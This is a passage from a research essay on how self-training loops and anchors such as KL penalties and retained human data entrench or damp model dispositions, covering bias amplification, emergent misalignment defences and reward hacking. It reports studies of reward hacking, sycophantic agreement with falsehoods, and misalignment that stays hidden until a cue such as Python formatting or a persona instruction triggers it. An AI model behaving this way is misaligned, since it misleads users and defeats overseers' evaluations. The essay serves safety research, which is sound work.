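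The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses its outputs. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto, the data contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and the pictures don't reveal which is which. A model that labels each picture with the likelier profession calls everyone a nurse, which makes the next training set more lopsided, while one that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps the ratio at two to one. They found the same pattern in text, where toxicity and repetition grew in the loop, but less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most probable continuation. The floor applies to the model's probabilities, so a model that always gives its most probable reply may never show a disposition with a 1% share.

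In practice, a bias can grow even when old data is kept. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 in a loop and found an increasingly right-leaning political bias. They tested remedies they call Preservation and Accumulation, and the bias kept growing even where model collapse had eased. They also traced collapse and bias to different sets of neurons. A loop can therefore pass every test for collapse while a disposition drifts. These results are consistent with the floor, which permits a lot of growth when the human share is small, and with Taori and Hashimoto's limit, which is loose when δ is large.

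### Chains of learners

In most of these results, a model copies whatever is in its training data. Research on human language instead started from the assumption that learners have expectations of their own. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from examples, produces new examples, and passes them to the next person, who learns only from those.

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of ideal learners who all have the same prior, the probabilities they initially assign to the possible languages. Each learner uses Bayes's rule to update the prior on the examples it hears, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's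 prior probability, whatever language the chain began with.

Suppose a learner's language is distributed according to the prior. The language and the examples it produces then have the joint distribution that the next learner assumes when applying Bayes's rule. The next learner's language must therefore follow the prior too, and so must every later one. Standard results on random processes show that a chain of learners converges to the prior from any starting point, provided it can't become permanently stuck in one language.

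Suppose there are two languages, A and B, with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Each learner hears one utterance, which matches the speaker's language 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that the first learner uses A is 37%. That chance rises to 57% for the second learner and 77% for the fifth, approaching 80%. If learners heard more utterances, they would copy more faithfully, and the chance would approach the same 80% more slowly.

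This changes if learners always choose the most probable language. When utterances are 90% reliable, learners follow what they hear, and in the long run each language appears half the time. If reliability drops to 75%, the prior outweighs the evidence and everyone speaks A. Griffiths and Kalish show more generally that the long-run behaviour of such learners depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior.

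The result suggests that in a loop with no human text, the original data will fade and the learner's own tendencies will take over. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, describe this as a point where learners are taught only what they already know. They also show that making each training session slightly longer than the one before can prevent this.

Retained human text reduces the prior's effect but doesn't eliminate it. If 20% of learners, chosen at random, hear a human speaker of B instead of the previous learner, the long-run share of A falls from 80% to 65%. If learners only repeated what they heard, it would fall to zero. So a model whose own tendencies differ from the human text may settle somewhere between the two.

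### From human learners to language models

A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is how it tends to behave before it receives the current round's data. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, measured this in GPT-4 without any training, using chains of prompts in which each answer shaped the next question. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. The resulting distributions looked much like those from earlier experiments with people, in tasks from judging causes to guessing how long cakes take to bake. At least for these questions, the tendencies that a chain brings out resemble human ones, even after many steps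 without human input.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues add a filter to each generation and assume that learners act on their most probable hypothesis. They prove that the chain converges to a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter. This process would usually lose a minority output that ties for the highest reward, whereas Ferbach and colleagues' loop keeps it. A habit that appears in 5% of outputs, and that the filter does not select for or against, would tend to disappear, and a habit that the model already favours would take over.

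To test this, Ren and colleagues had models invent acronyms, using their previous inventions as examples. The models preferred acronyms that were also common words. In one set-up, the first batch of 20 contained between two and ten such words. After repeated rounds with no filter, the proportion passed 90% in four of the five cases. With a filter that let through only uncommon acronyms, the proportion ended between 22% and 50%. Similarly, when they repeatedly trained a Llama 2 model with DPO, its replies grew longer. Telling the judge model to prefer concise replies slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness. Both remedies worked because the researchers knew which bias to look for.

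Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations of training with two 7-billion-parameter models. Every generation restarted from the same base model, which is the closest practical equivalent of learners who share a prior. They measured how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. This measure fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in loops that began with natural text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 in loops that began with artificially regular text. Discarding 30% of the passages at random made no difference. Keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of whether they conveyed information held the measure at 0.48.

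The similar endpoints suggest that the base model mattered more than the initial text. But they are weak evidence of convergence to a prior, because scores were still falling in the last generations and two loops can match on one measure while their text differs in many other ways. Scores in both loops also rose for about three generations before falling, whereas Ren and colleagues' theory predicts steady amplification.

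Guo and colleagues call the relation between language models and iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. Nobody has established when ordinary fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian updating, and Zhu and Griffiths note that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The theory also requires every generation to have the same prior. Many developers continue training the latest model instead of restarting from the base, so the prior changes with each generation. In that case, the predicted convergence to the starting model's tendencies is at best a rough guide.

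### Documents and conversations

The most serious problem with the floor argument is that it treats everything a model writes as a single distribution. The outputs Ferbach and colleagues study have no prompts. But a language model's output depends on its context, and the model can learn different writing habits for forum threads and assistant replies.

Suppose a fifth of the training data is human documents, in which people agree with 5% of confident falsehoods. The rest is conversations between users and an assistant, from which a filter has removed every instance of such agreement. The overall rate of agreement is then 1%, which is exactly the floor. But a model that perfectly separates the two contexts will agree with falsehoods 5% of the time when it continues a document and never when it answers as an assistant.

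The inequality does hold within each context, if α is the human share of the data for that context:

`share in a context ≥ human-written fraction of its data × human share in that context`

If people wrote none of the assistant replies, the floor for those replies is zero, and the retained text also loses the protective effect it was supposed to have. If raters favour agreement by a factor of 1.2, a model that treats conversations separately from human text can reach 67% agreement in conversations after twenty rounds, even though a fifth of its training data is human text in which the rate stays at 5%.

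It is uncertain how far real models separate the two contexts. Conversations usually have a distinctive format, which makes them easy to tell apart from documents. Ren and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the instructions shifted which answers a model favoured, so its tendencies depend on the prompt. But the same weights produce both kinds of text, so training on documents probably influences replies somewhat. None of the loop experiments measures how much. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language models wrote only stories, and Taori and Hashimoto assume that people and models respond to the same distribution of inputs.

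Until someone measures this, a disposition's rate in the corpus is a poor estimate of its rate in the assistant. Mixing pretraining text into reward training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, sets a reliable minimum for that rate only in text that resembles the pretraining documents. To set a minimum for conversations, developers would have to keep human-written assistant replies in the training data, which would preserve the habits of the people who wrote them.

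## When does anchoring entrench an unwanted disposition, and when does it damp one?

An anchor entrenches a disposition if the disposition ends up more frequent than it would after the same training without an anchor, and damps it if the disposition ends up less frequent. Which happens depends mainly on selection pressure.

### The same loop with and without an anchor

The loop with retained human data can be reduced to two outcomes, agreeing with a falsehood or not. Suppose that the human text and the starting model both show 5% agreement, and that selection multiplies the odds of agreement among the model's own replies by a factor m in each round. With a retained share of α and exact copying, an agreement rate of p in one round becomes

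`p' = αh + (1 − α) · mp / (1 − p + mp)`

in the next, where h is the 5% rate in the human text. Setting α to zero removes the anchor. The loop eventually settles at these rates:

| What selection does to the odds each round | No anchor | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles them (m = 2) | 100% | 63% | 11% |
| Leaves them alone (m = 1) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Halves them (m = 0.5) | 0% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

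Anchoring entrenches a disposition that selection would otherwise remove, and damps one that selection favours. It preserves dispositions that selection doesn't affect. A larger retained share strengthens both the entrenching and the damping.

This illustrative model ignores chance, keeps m constant and treats everything the language model writes as one kind of text. The middle row also depends on the starting model matching the human text, since retained text would pull any other starting rate towards 5%.

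A KL penalty towards a fixed reference follows the same rule. Under the odds formula, the trained model's odds of showing a disposition are a finite multiple of the reference odds, whereas training without the penalty would keep pushing the disposition's rate towards 0% or 100%. The penalty entrenches rare dispositions less than retained data does, because it sets no fixed minimum rate.

The table also shows that a weak anchor can fail to contain a disposition that selection favours. If α is the human share of the data and selection multiplies the odds of agreement by m, each round multiplies agreement by roughly (1 − α)m while it is rare. Agreement therefore keeps growing unless α is larger than 1 − 1/m. When selection doubles the odds, more than half the data has to be human to prevent this growth. With a 20% human share, agreement reaches 59% after ten rounds, compared with 98% without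 an anchor. When raters favour agreement by a factor of only 1.2, the threshold is 17%, and a 20% share holds agreement at 15% in the long run.

Below the threshold, cleaner human text hardly helps. If the disposition's rate in human text fell from 5% to 0.1%, the 63% in the top row would fall only to 60%, because selection amplifies what remains. Above the threshold, the same change would cut the 11% to 0.3%. Where selection works against the disposition, cleaning the human text lowers the final rate roughly in proportion, from 1.7% to 0.03% at α = 0.2. A developer whose filter favours an unwanted disposition therefore needs to fix the filter or retain much more human data. Cleaning the human data helps more when the filter opposes the disposition.

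### Reward checkers that make mistakes

In this model, m is assumed. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the direction of selection from the error rates of a reward checker. They study reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic checker marks each solution right or wrong but sometimes errs. They define J as the share of correct solutions that the checker rewards minus the share of incorrect solutions that it rewards. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a checker with a negative J is more likely to reward an incorrect solution than a correct one.

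They approximate training with GRPO as a continuous process. If p is the share of bad outputs on a prompt and there is no KL penalty, then

`rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · C · [p(1 − p)]²`

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and C is a positive number that depends on how concentrated the good and bad outputs are. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the outcome. Bad outputs eventually disappear if J is positive and replace the good ones if it is negative. If J is zero, the reward makes bad outputs neither more nor less common. A checker that makes mistakes but is still better than chance slows learning without changing the final result.

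To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems without a KL penalty and randomly corrupted the checker's verdicts. The model initially solved 12.8% of held-out problems at the first attempt. Two passes through the training data raised that to 20.8% with an uncorrupted checker, 18.6% with a J of 0.7 and 13.4% with a J of zero. A checker that rewarded 60% of wrong solutions and 50% of right ones reduced it to 0.16%. The runs confirm the direction of change but were too short to show whether a useful checker eventually eliminates bad outputs.

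A KL penalty adds a second term to the equation:

`−β · p(1 − p) · (log-odds of p − log-odds of p_ref)`

where p_ref is the share of bad outputs in the reference model. The gap in log-odds grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so p settles somewhere in between. It settles below p_ref if the checker beats chance, at p_ref if the checker is no better than chance, and above p_ref if the checker is misleading. These outcomes match the rows of the table. Rad and colleagues conclude that a penalty can prevent extreme collapse but can't turn a misleading checker into a useful one. Since they ran every experiment without a penalty, this part of their work is theory only.

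Their equation can have more than one stable resting point for the bad share p under the penalty, although they state that there is always just one. Suppose the reference model is bad 99% of the time, the checker rewards 60% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, and ηC is 50 times β. The stable resting points are then at about 98.7% and 43%. Training that starts at the reference stops at 98.7%, whereas without the penalty the same checker would eventually remove the bad outputs. If the reference is instead bad 1% of the time and the checker rewards 40% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, the bad share stops at 1.3% rather than rising to the other stable point at 57%.

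This happens because the push from the reward weakens faster than the pull from the penalty when nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad. The exact optimum in the odds formula does not show this effect, so the approximation may be causing it. If real training behaves this way, an anchor to a very bad reference is harder to overcome than the odds formula implies.

### When the reference is better than the training data

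The best experimental evidence that a KL penalty can suppress a bad disposition comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models therefore risk producing a broadly misaligned model by accident.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences on two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each contained 6,000 examples, of which they used 5,400 for training. The defences were:

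- A KL penalty towards the original model, calculated on the training examples.
- LDIFS, a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations.
- Persona-vector steering. The researchers take the average difference between the model's activations when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful, and add this "evil" vector to the activations during training. The added vector already supplies the trait, so training has less reason to build it into the weights. Afterwards, they stop adding the vector.
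- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training set. An improved version, Interleaving++, selects examples that an aligned model finds much more probable than deliberately misaligned models do, and leaves out refusals.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The bad answers then follow from the instruction, so the model has less reason to learn them as its normal behaviour.

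They then repeatedly asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
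| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Interleaving, 5% random examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Interleaving++, 5% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. On the larger model, it also cut the rate of misaligned answers after training on bad legal advice from 41% to 6%. Inoculation prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

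The researchers calculated the penalty only on the narrow training examples, yet it also protected behaviour on unrelated questions. Anchoring damped the disposition here because the training data pushed towards it and the reference model almost entirely lacked it. But the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty brought broad misalignment back.

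The penalty also weakened what the model learned from the training data. Kaczér and colleagues treat the narrow bad behaviour as a stand-in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so they count losing it as a drawback. Under the penalty, misaligned answers within the training domain fell from 52% to 26% for code and from 23% to 9% for legal advice. Tripling the penalty's strength nearly eliminated broad misalignment from legal advice, but it nearly eliminated the narrow behaviour too. Interleaving++ kept the narrow behaviour close to its level without any defence.

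The same drawback was clearer in a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping plus and times so that 4 + 2 equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of these problems, depending on the change. With the KL penalty, it solved 0% or 1%, the same as before training. None of the other defences had this effect.

The penalty doesn't always prevent new learning. On questions about Faroese texts, which the original model got all wrong, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 42% without the penalty and 45% with it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β at 0.1, but fell to 61% with β at 1. Persona-vector steering, among the best defences in fine-tuning, prevented any improvement in this test and cut accuracy to 38% at the higher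 strength.

Kaczér and colleagues assumed that the original model was aligned, and their tests supported this, with about one misaligned answer in 1,200. The rule predicts that if the reference were misaligned and the training data good, the same penalty would hold back the improvement. They didn't test this by anchoring a model to a misaligned reference. The closest evidence is the changed-symbols test, in which the original model's habit was wrong for the task and the penalty preserved it.

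### References that are confidently wrong

Kaczér and colleagues leave open why the penalty blocked the new arithmetic but not Faroese. One plausible explanation is that the original model is much more confident about arithmetic. It gives almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so any other answer is extremely improbable and carries a large penalty. It is probably much less confident about answers in Faroese.

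Earlier work on simulated robots supports this explanation. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied robots that learn by trial and error while a KL penalty keeps them close to a neural network that imitates an expert. In situations unlike the expert's demonstrations, the imitator became more certain about what to do, even where its predictions were poor. The penalty for choosing a different action grows with the inverse square of the spread of the imitator's action distribution, so halving the spread quadruples the penalty. This made learning slow and unstable. The robots learned much better with an imitator whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations.

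DPO can also slow down when the reference favours the worse of two replies. It measures progress by how much more the model favours the better reply than the reference does. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that with such a reference, the training signal shrinks once the model outperforms the reference, even while the model still favours the worse reply. Suppose the reference is 19 times as likely to agree with a falsehood as to correct it. When training has reduced the model's ratio to 4, the model still agrees four times out of five. With a penalty strength of 1, the signal from this pair has already fallen from 50% of its maximum to 17%. With a strength of 0.1, it is still 46%, so this matters mainly when the anchor is strong.

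### When selection is silent

Selection does not act on a disposition when the reward is neutral towards it or when the training prompts never bring it out. The disposition can still change as a side effect of other training. Kaczér and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they fine-tuned a model on *good* code without a defence. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0.1% to 1.3% in a single run.

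An anchor is likely to reduce such side effects, as it did when the training data was bad, so the final model resembles the starting model on the untested behaviour. This is useful if the original habit was good, but it also makes training less likely to remove a bad habit by accident.

Little or no drift is reassuring only if someone has already measured the disposition in the starting model and found its level acceptable. A model that agrees with 5% of falsehoods before and after training has zero drift, and a developer who looks only at drift might conclude that it is safe. Drift can also be an improvement, as when that rate falls from 5% to 0.04%.

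The measurement also covers only the prompts that someone tried. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python text, the rates were 22% and 31% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. These answers were broadly misaligned, not merely insecure code. More samples of the standard questions would not have revealed this, because the behaviour depended on a cue that those questions lacked.

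Dubiński and colleagues note that interleaving relies on the same kind of mixing, so it could also hide misalignment. They found a similar problem with inoculation prompting. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When prompted without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

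They did not test KL penalties, so it is unclear whether a penalty also leaves behaviour that particular cues can trigger. Kaczér and colleagues tested the KL penalty on general questions and on questions from the training domain, but they didn't search for such cues. The low misalignment rates they found show that the penalty suppressed misalignment on those questions, but don't rule it out elsewhere.

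### When resistance to change is an advantage

Anchoring helps when the starting model is better than the model the reward would produce. It often is, because a reward usually only approximates what its designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, as Ziegler and colleagues did, for using a KL penalty because it keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are accurate.

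Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a theorem. They call the stated reward a proxy and assume that it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the behaviour of a base model. They then prove that

`true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]`

where both improvements are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base model. The term χ² measures distance from the base model and penalises making rare behaviour common much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the proxy improves by 0.9 standard deviations, χ² is 1 and r is 0.8, the true reward must improve by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If r is only 0.3, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a related guarantee for the worst true reward that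 is consistent with a given correlation.

In a language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base model scored 16.4 on the true reward. Training without an anchor reduced that to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8. In a traffic simulator whose proxy rewarded average speed, unanchored cars learned to block motorway entrances so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. With a KL penalty, the cars outperformed the simulated human drivers that served as the base. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which a real developer can't observe.

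In a simulator of pandemic policy, anchoring prevented a serious failure but also prevented almost all of the possible improvement. The base policy scored −12.3, and training without an anchor lowered the score to −29.6. Training with a KL penalty gave a score of −12.2, while training directly on the true reward gave −2.7. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as performing worse than the base model, so a trained model that keeps all of the base model's faults does not count as reward hacking under their definition.

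Developers often don't know whether selection will increase or reduce a disposition. If the disposition is rare, anchoring is usually the better choice. In the illustrative loop with 60% human text, the anchor prevents 89 percentage points of growth if selection doubles the odds of the disposition, and less than 4 points of reduction if selection halves them. If the human text and the starting model both showed the disposition 60% of the time, the loop would settle at 69% with doubled odds and 49% with halved odds, so the anchor would prevent 31 points of growth or 49 points of reduction. This comparison assumes that harm is proportional to frequency. For an action that could do irreversible damage, even the 3.8% frequency that the anchor preserves in the rare case may be unacceptable.

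Removing the anchor altogether brings back the risk of meaningless text, as *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes. A possible compromise is to anchor only some behaviour. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a general KL penalty was either too weak to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests or strong enough to interfere with the new task.

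They instead compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained version and identified words and word fragments that safety training had made more likely, such as "cannot". Making 50 of these more probable in the pretrained model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random words had almost no effect. They then applied the penalty mainly to these words during fine-tuning. Across several models, harmful requests succeeded 6% to 9% of the time on one test and 14% to 30% on another, and task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The method requires a model that developers already trust to refuse harmful requests, because the comparison with that model determines which behaviour the penalty protects.

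## How much of a finished model's bias comes from its starting model and human text?

The examples so far assumed that a habit such as agreeing with falsehoods was already in the starting model or the human text. For real biases, this has to be measured. Researchers have measured it for some ordinary human biases, such as being swayed by wording or assuming a nurse is a woman. They swapped parts of the training process between models and ran self-training loops alongside loops that used only human text.

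### Swapping the instruction data

Two finished models usually differ in both their pretraining and their fine-tuning data, so comparing them can't show which one a bias came from. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping the fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of instructions with example answers, and T5's developers had used another such collection, Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each pretrained model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, producing 12 fine-tuned models.

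They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version with a biasing element added. For example, they asked a model acting as a manager what share of a resource to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means the biasing element had no systematic effect, and a positive score means it shifted the answers in the direction it tends to shift people's.

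The models' scores grouped more clearly by pretraining than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are fully separate, was 0.104 for groups that shared a pretrained model and 0.028 for groups that shared instruction data. Random groups scored 0.014. Only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant. When the researchers compared individual test scenarios instead of averages for each bias, the scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were significant, so the instruction data also had a detectable effect.

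A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low. On average, two models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer than two models with different pretraining. For shared instruction data, the figure was about 4%. In the published scores for each bias, averaged over seeds, changing the instruction data moved a score by about 0.10, and changing the pretrained model moved it by about 0.12. Some of each figure is random variation between seeds. Pretraining mattered more in this experiment, but not by much for a typical bias.

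The pretrained model's influence varied a lot between biases. The framing effect, in which equivalent wordings lead to different choices, depended mainly on the pretrained model. OLMo scored 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after Flan, while T5 scored 0.13 and 0.11. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depended mainly on the instruction data. OLMo and T5 scored 0.19 and 0.17 after Tulu-2, but −0.09 and −0.02 after Flan.

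Fine-tuning also produced large biases where the pretrained models had shown almost none. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically invalid arguments, the pretrained OLMo and T5 scored 0.00 and 0.03, and the versions their developers had fine-tuned scored 0.53 and 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. If so, a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed it. The reference model is usually a fine-tuned one, so a KL penalty would preserve the larger bias.

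The experiment probably understates what full fine-tuning can do. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights (LoRA) and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions of T5 kept most of the gain in general knowledge, but some biases were much smaller. They averaged 0.19 on both status quo bias and favouring one's own group, while the developers' own Flan-trained T5 scored 0.86 and 0.90. Single runs were also unreliable. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias.

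They also checked the result on six fully fine-tuned models that other teams had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. These models again grouped more clearly by pretraining than by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation could not have passed the 5% significance test they used in the main experiment.

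The effect of "pretraining" here isn't the effect of human text alone, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from those of the corpus. It also provides little evidence about stereotypes, since the average stereotyping scores were all too close to zero to distinguish from noise.

### Gender bias over repeated rounds

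In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked gender bias through a self-training loop. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 27,752 human-written professional biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They measured the bias by showing the model new biographies and asking it to choose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The overall gender gap is the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points, which gives large differences extra weight.

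The gap was 10.3 before any training on biographies and 13.2 after the first round of training on human ones. The researchers then either repeated the human biographies or switched to biographies written by the model. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of a human biography. In few-shot generation, it wrote a new biography after seeing three human examples. Each later round of training either continued from the latest model or restarted from a fixed one. The paper is inconsistent about whether this fixed model was the original Qwen model or the one already trained on human biographies.

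| Training after the first human round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, continuing | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded, restarting | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, continuing | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Few-shot, restarting | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

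Human text raised the gap once, and repeating it caused no further growth. The gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2, always above its original level. Model-written text then increased it further. At the peak of 20.4, about half of the gap came from the original model, about a seventh from the first round of human biographies, and the remaining third from self-training. This division is rough because root mean squares aren't strictly additive.

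For example, the original model recognised male and female attorneys equally often when the alternative was paralegal. After training on human biographies, it recognised male attorneys 20 percentage points more often than female attorneys, and the gap grew to 49 points after five rounds of continued seeded training. The original model recognised male nurses 4 points less often than female nurses, and 43 points less often by the end.

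Nobody filtered the biographies to favour stereotypes, so selection doesn't explain the growth. One possible cause, which the experiment didn't test, is the sampling temperature. Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. If a model would otherwise write "she" in 70% of cases and "he" in 30%, this setting raises "she" to 72%. If each new model exactly reproduced the word frequencies in the previous model's text, five rounds would raise it to 81%.

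With a 30-token opening, about 48% of the average seeded biography was human-written, more than the 20% in many of the earlier examples, yet the gap still grew. But the human text was always the opening, so it gave the model no examples of how people finish a biography. The study did not test a mixture of complete human biographies and model-written ones, which would more closely match retained human data.

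With seeded generation, restarting from a fixed model lowered the peak gap from 20.4 to 18.3, although the gap was larger than under continued training for the first two rounds. With few-shot generation, restarting raised both the peak and the final gap. The gap did not return to 13.2 in either case. The differences may be partly chance, since the paper reports one series for each condition and the gap sometimes moved by more than four points between rounds. None of the four series that used model-written text showed the steady growth that iterated-learning theory predicts.

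Common quality measures would not have clearly revealed the growing gender gap. During continued seeded training, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap grew. The researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may partly reflect increasingly predictable text. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%. They also fell to 35% in the group trained only on human biographies, where the gap didn't grow, so a falling score doesn't reliably indicate growing bias.

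The evidence covers one small model and one kind of English text, though the GPT-2 loop in which political bias grew suggests the same conclusion.

### When repeated training reduces a bias

In the continued few-shot series, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. The decline is poor evidence that the model had become fairer, because the model also became less capable. Its accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-option test. A model that guessed every profession at random would have no gender gap. The gap for attorneys fell from 44 points to almost zero between the second and fifth rounds, but this could also happen if the model began giving the same answer for nearly everyone.

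Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. Proskurina and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a slightly altered version. In the continued seeded series, the share of stereotypical preferences rose from 58% to 61% after one round, then ended at 56%, the same as in the original model. On SoFA, another stereotype test, the bias score doubled over the same five rounds. A developer who used only CrowS-Pairs might have concluded that self-training had slightly reduced the bias.

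The evidence of decline is clearer for traits that researchers add deliberately. In one of Roe and colleagues' experiments, a superstitious optimism grew over successive rounds when introduced with 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when introduced with 26. The growth was hard to reproduce. When they repeated the later rounds with new random seeds, optimism grew again in none of ten attempts and sycophancy in five of ten. When they also retrained the first model in the chain, the growth never recurred. With more data, one trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

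In these experiments, each round restarted from a model that didn't have the added trait. The trait could pass to the next model only through text the previous model had written, so when that text conveyed it weakly, the next model stayed closer to its original behaviour. The gender gap, however, was already present in the original Qwen model. Restarting from an earlier model can therefore help remove a trait acquired during the loop, but it brings back any bias the earlier model already had.

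### Pretraining as an unintended anchor

Developers use much more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning, which might explain why some inherited biases persist. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the pretraining corpus acts as an anchor even when nobody intends it to. They call this elasticity. In their account, a pretrained model resists changes to its original behaviour, and a fine-tuned model tends to return to that behaviour under further training.

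Their theory treats a language model as a method of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller amount of new data. They prove that as the new data grows, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, and that it worsens faster for the smaller one, roughly in proportion to the difference in size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

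`F ∝ |D| · ΔKL`

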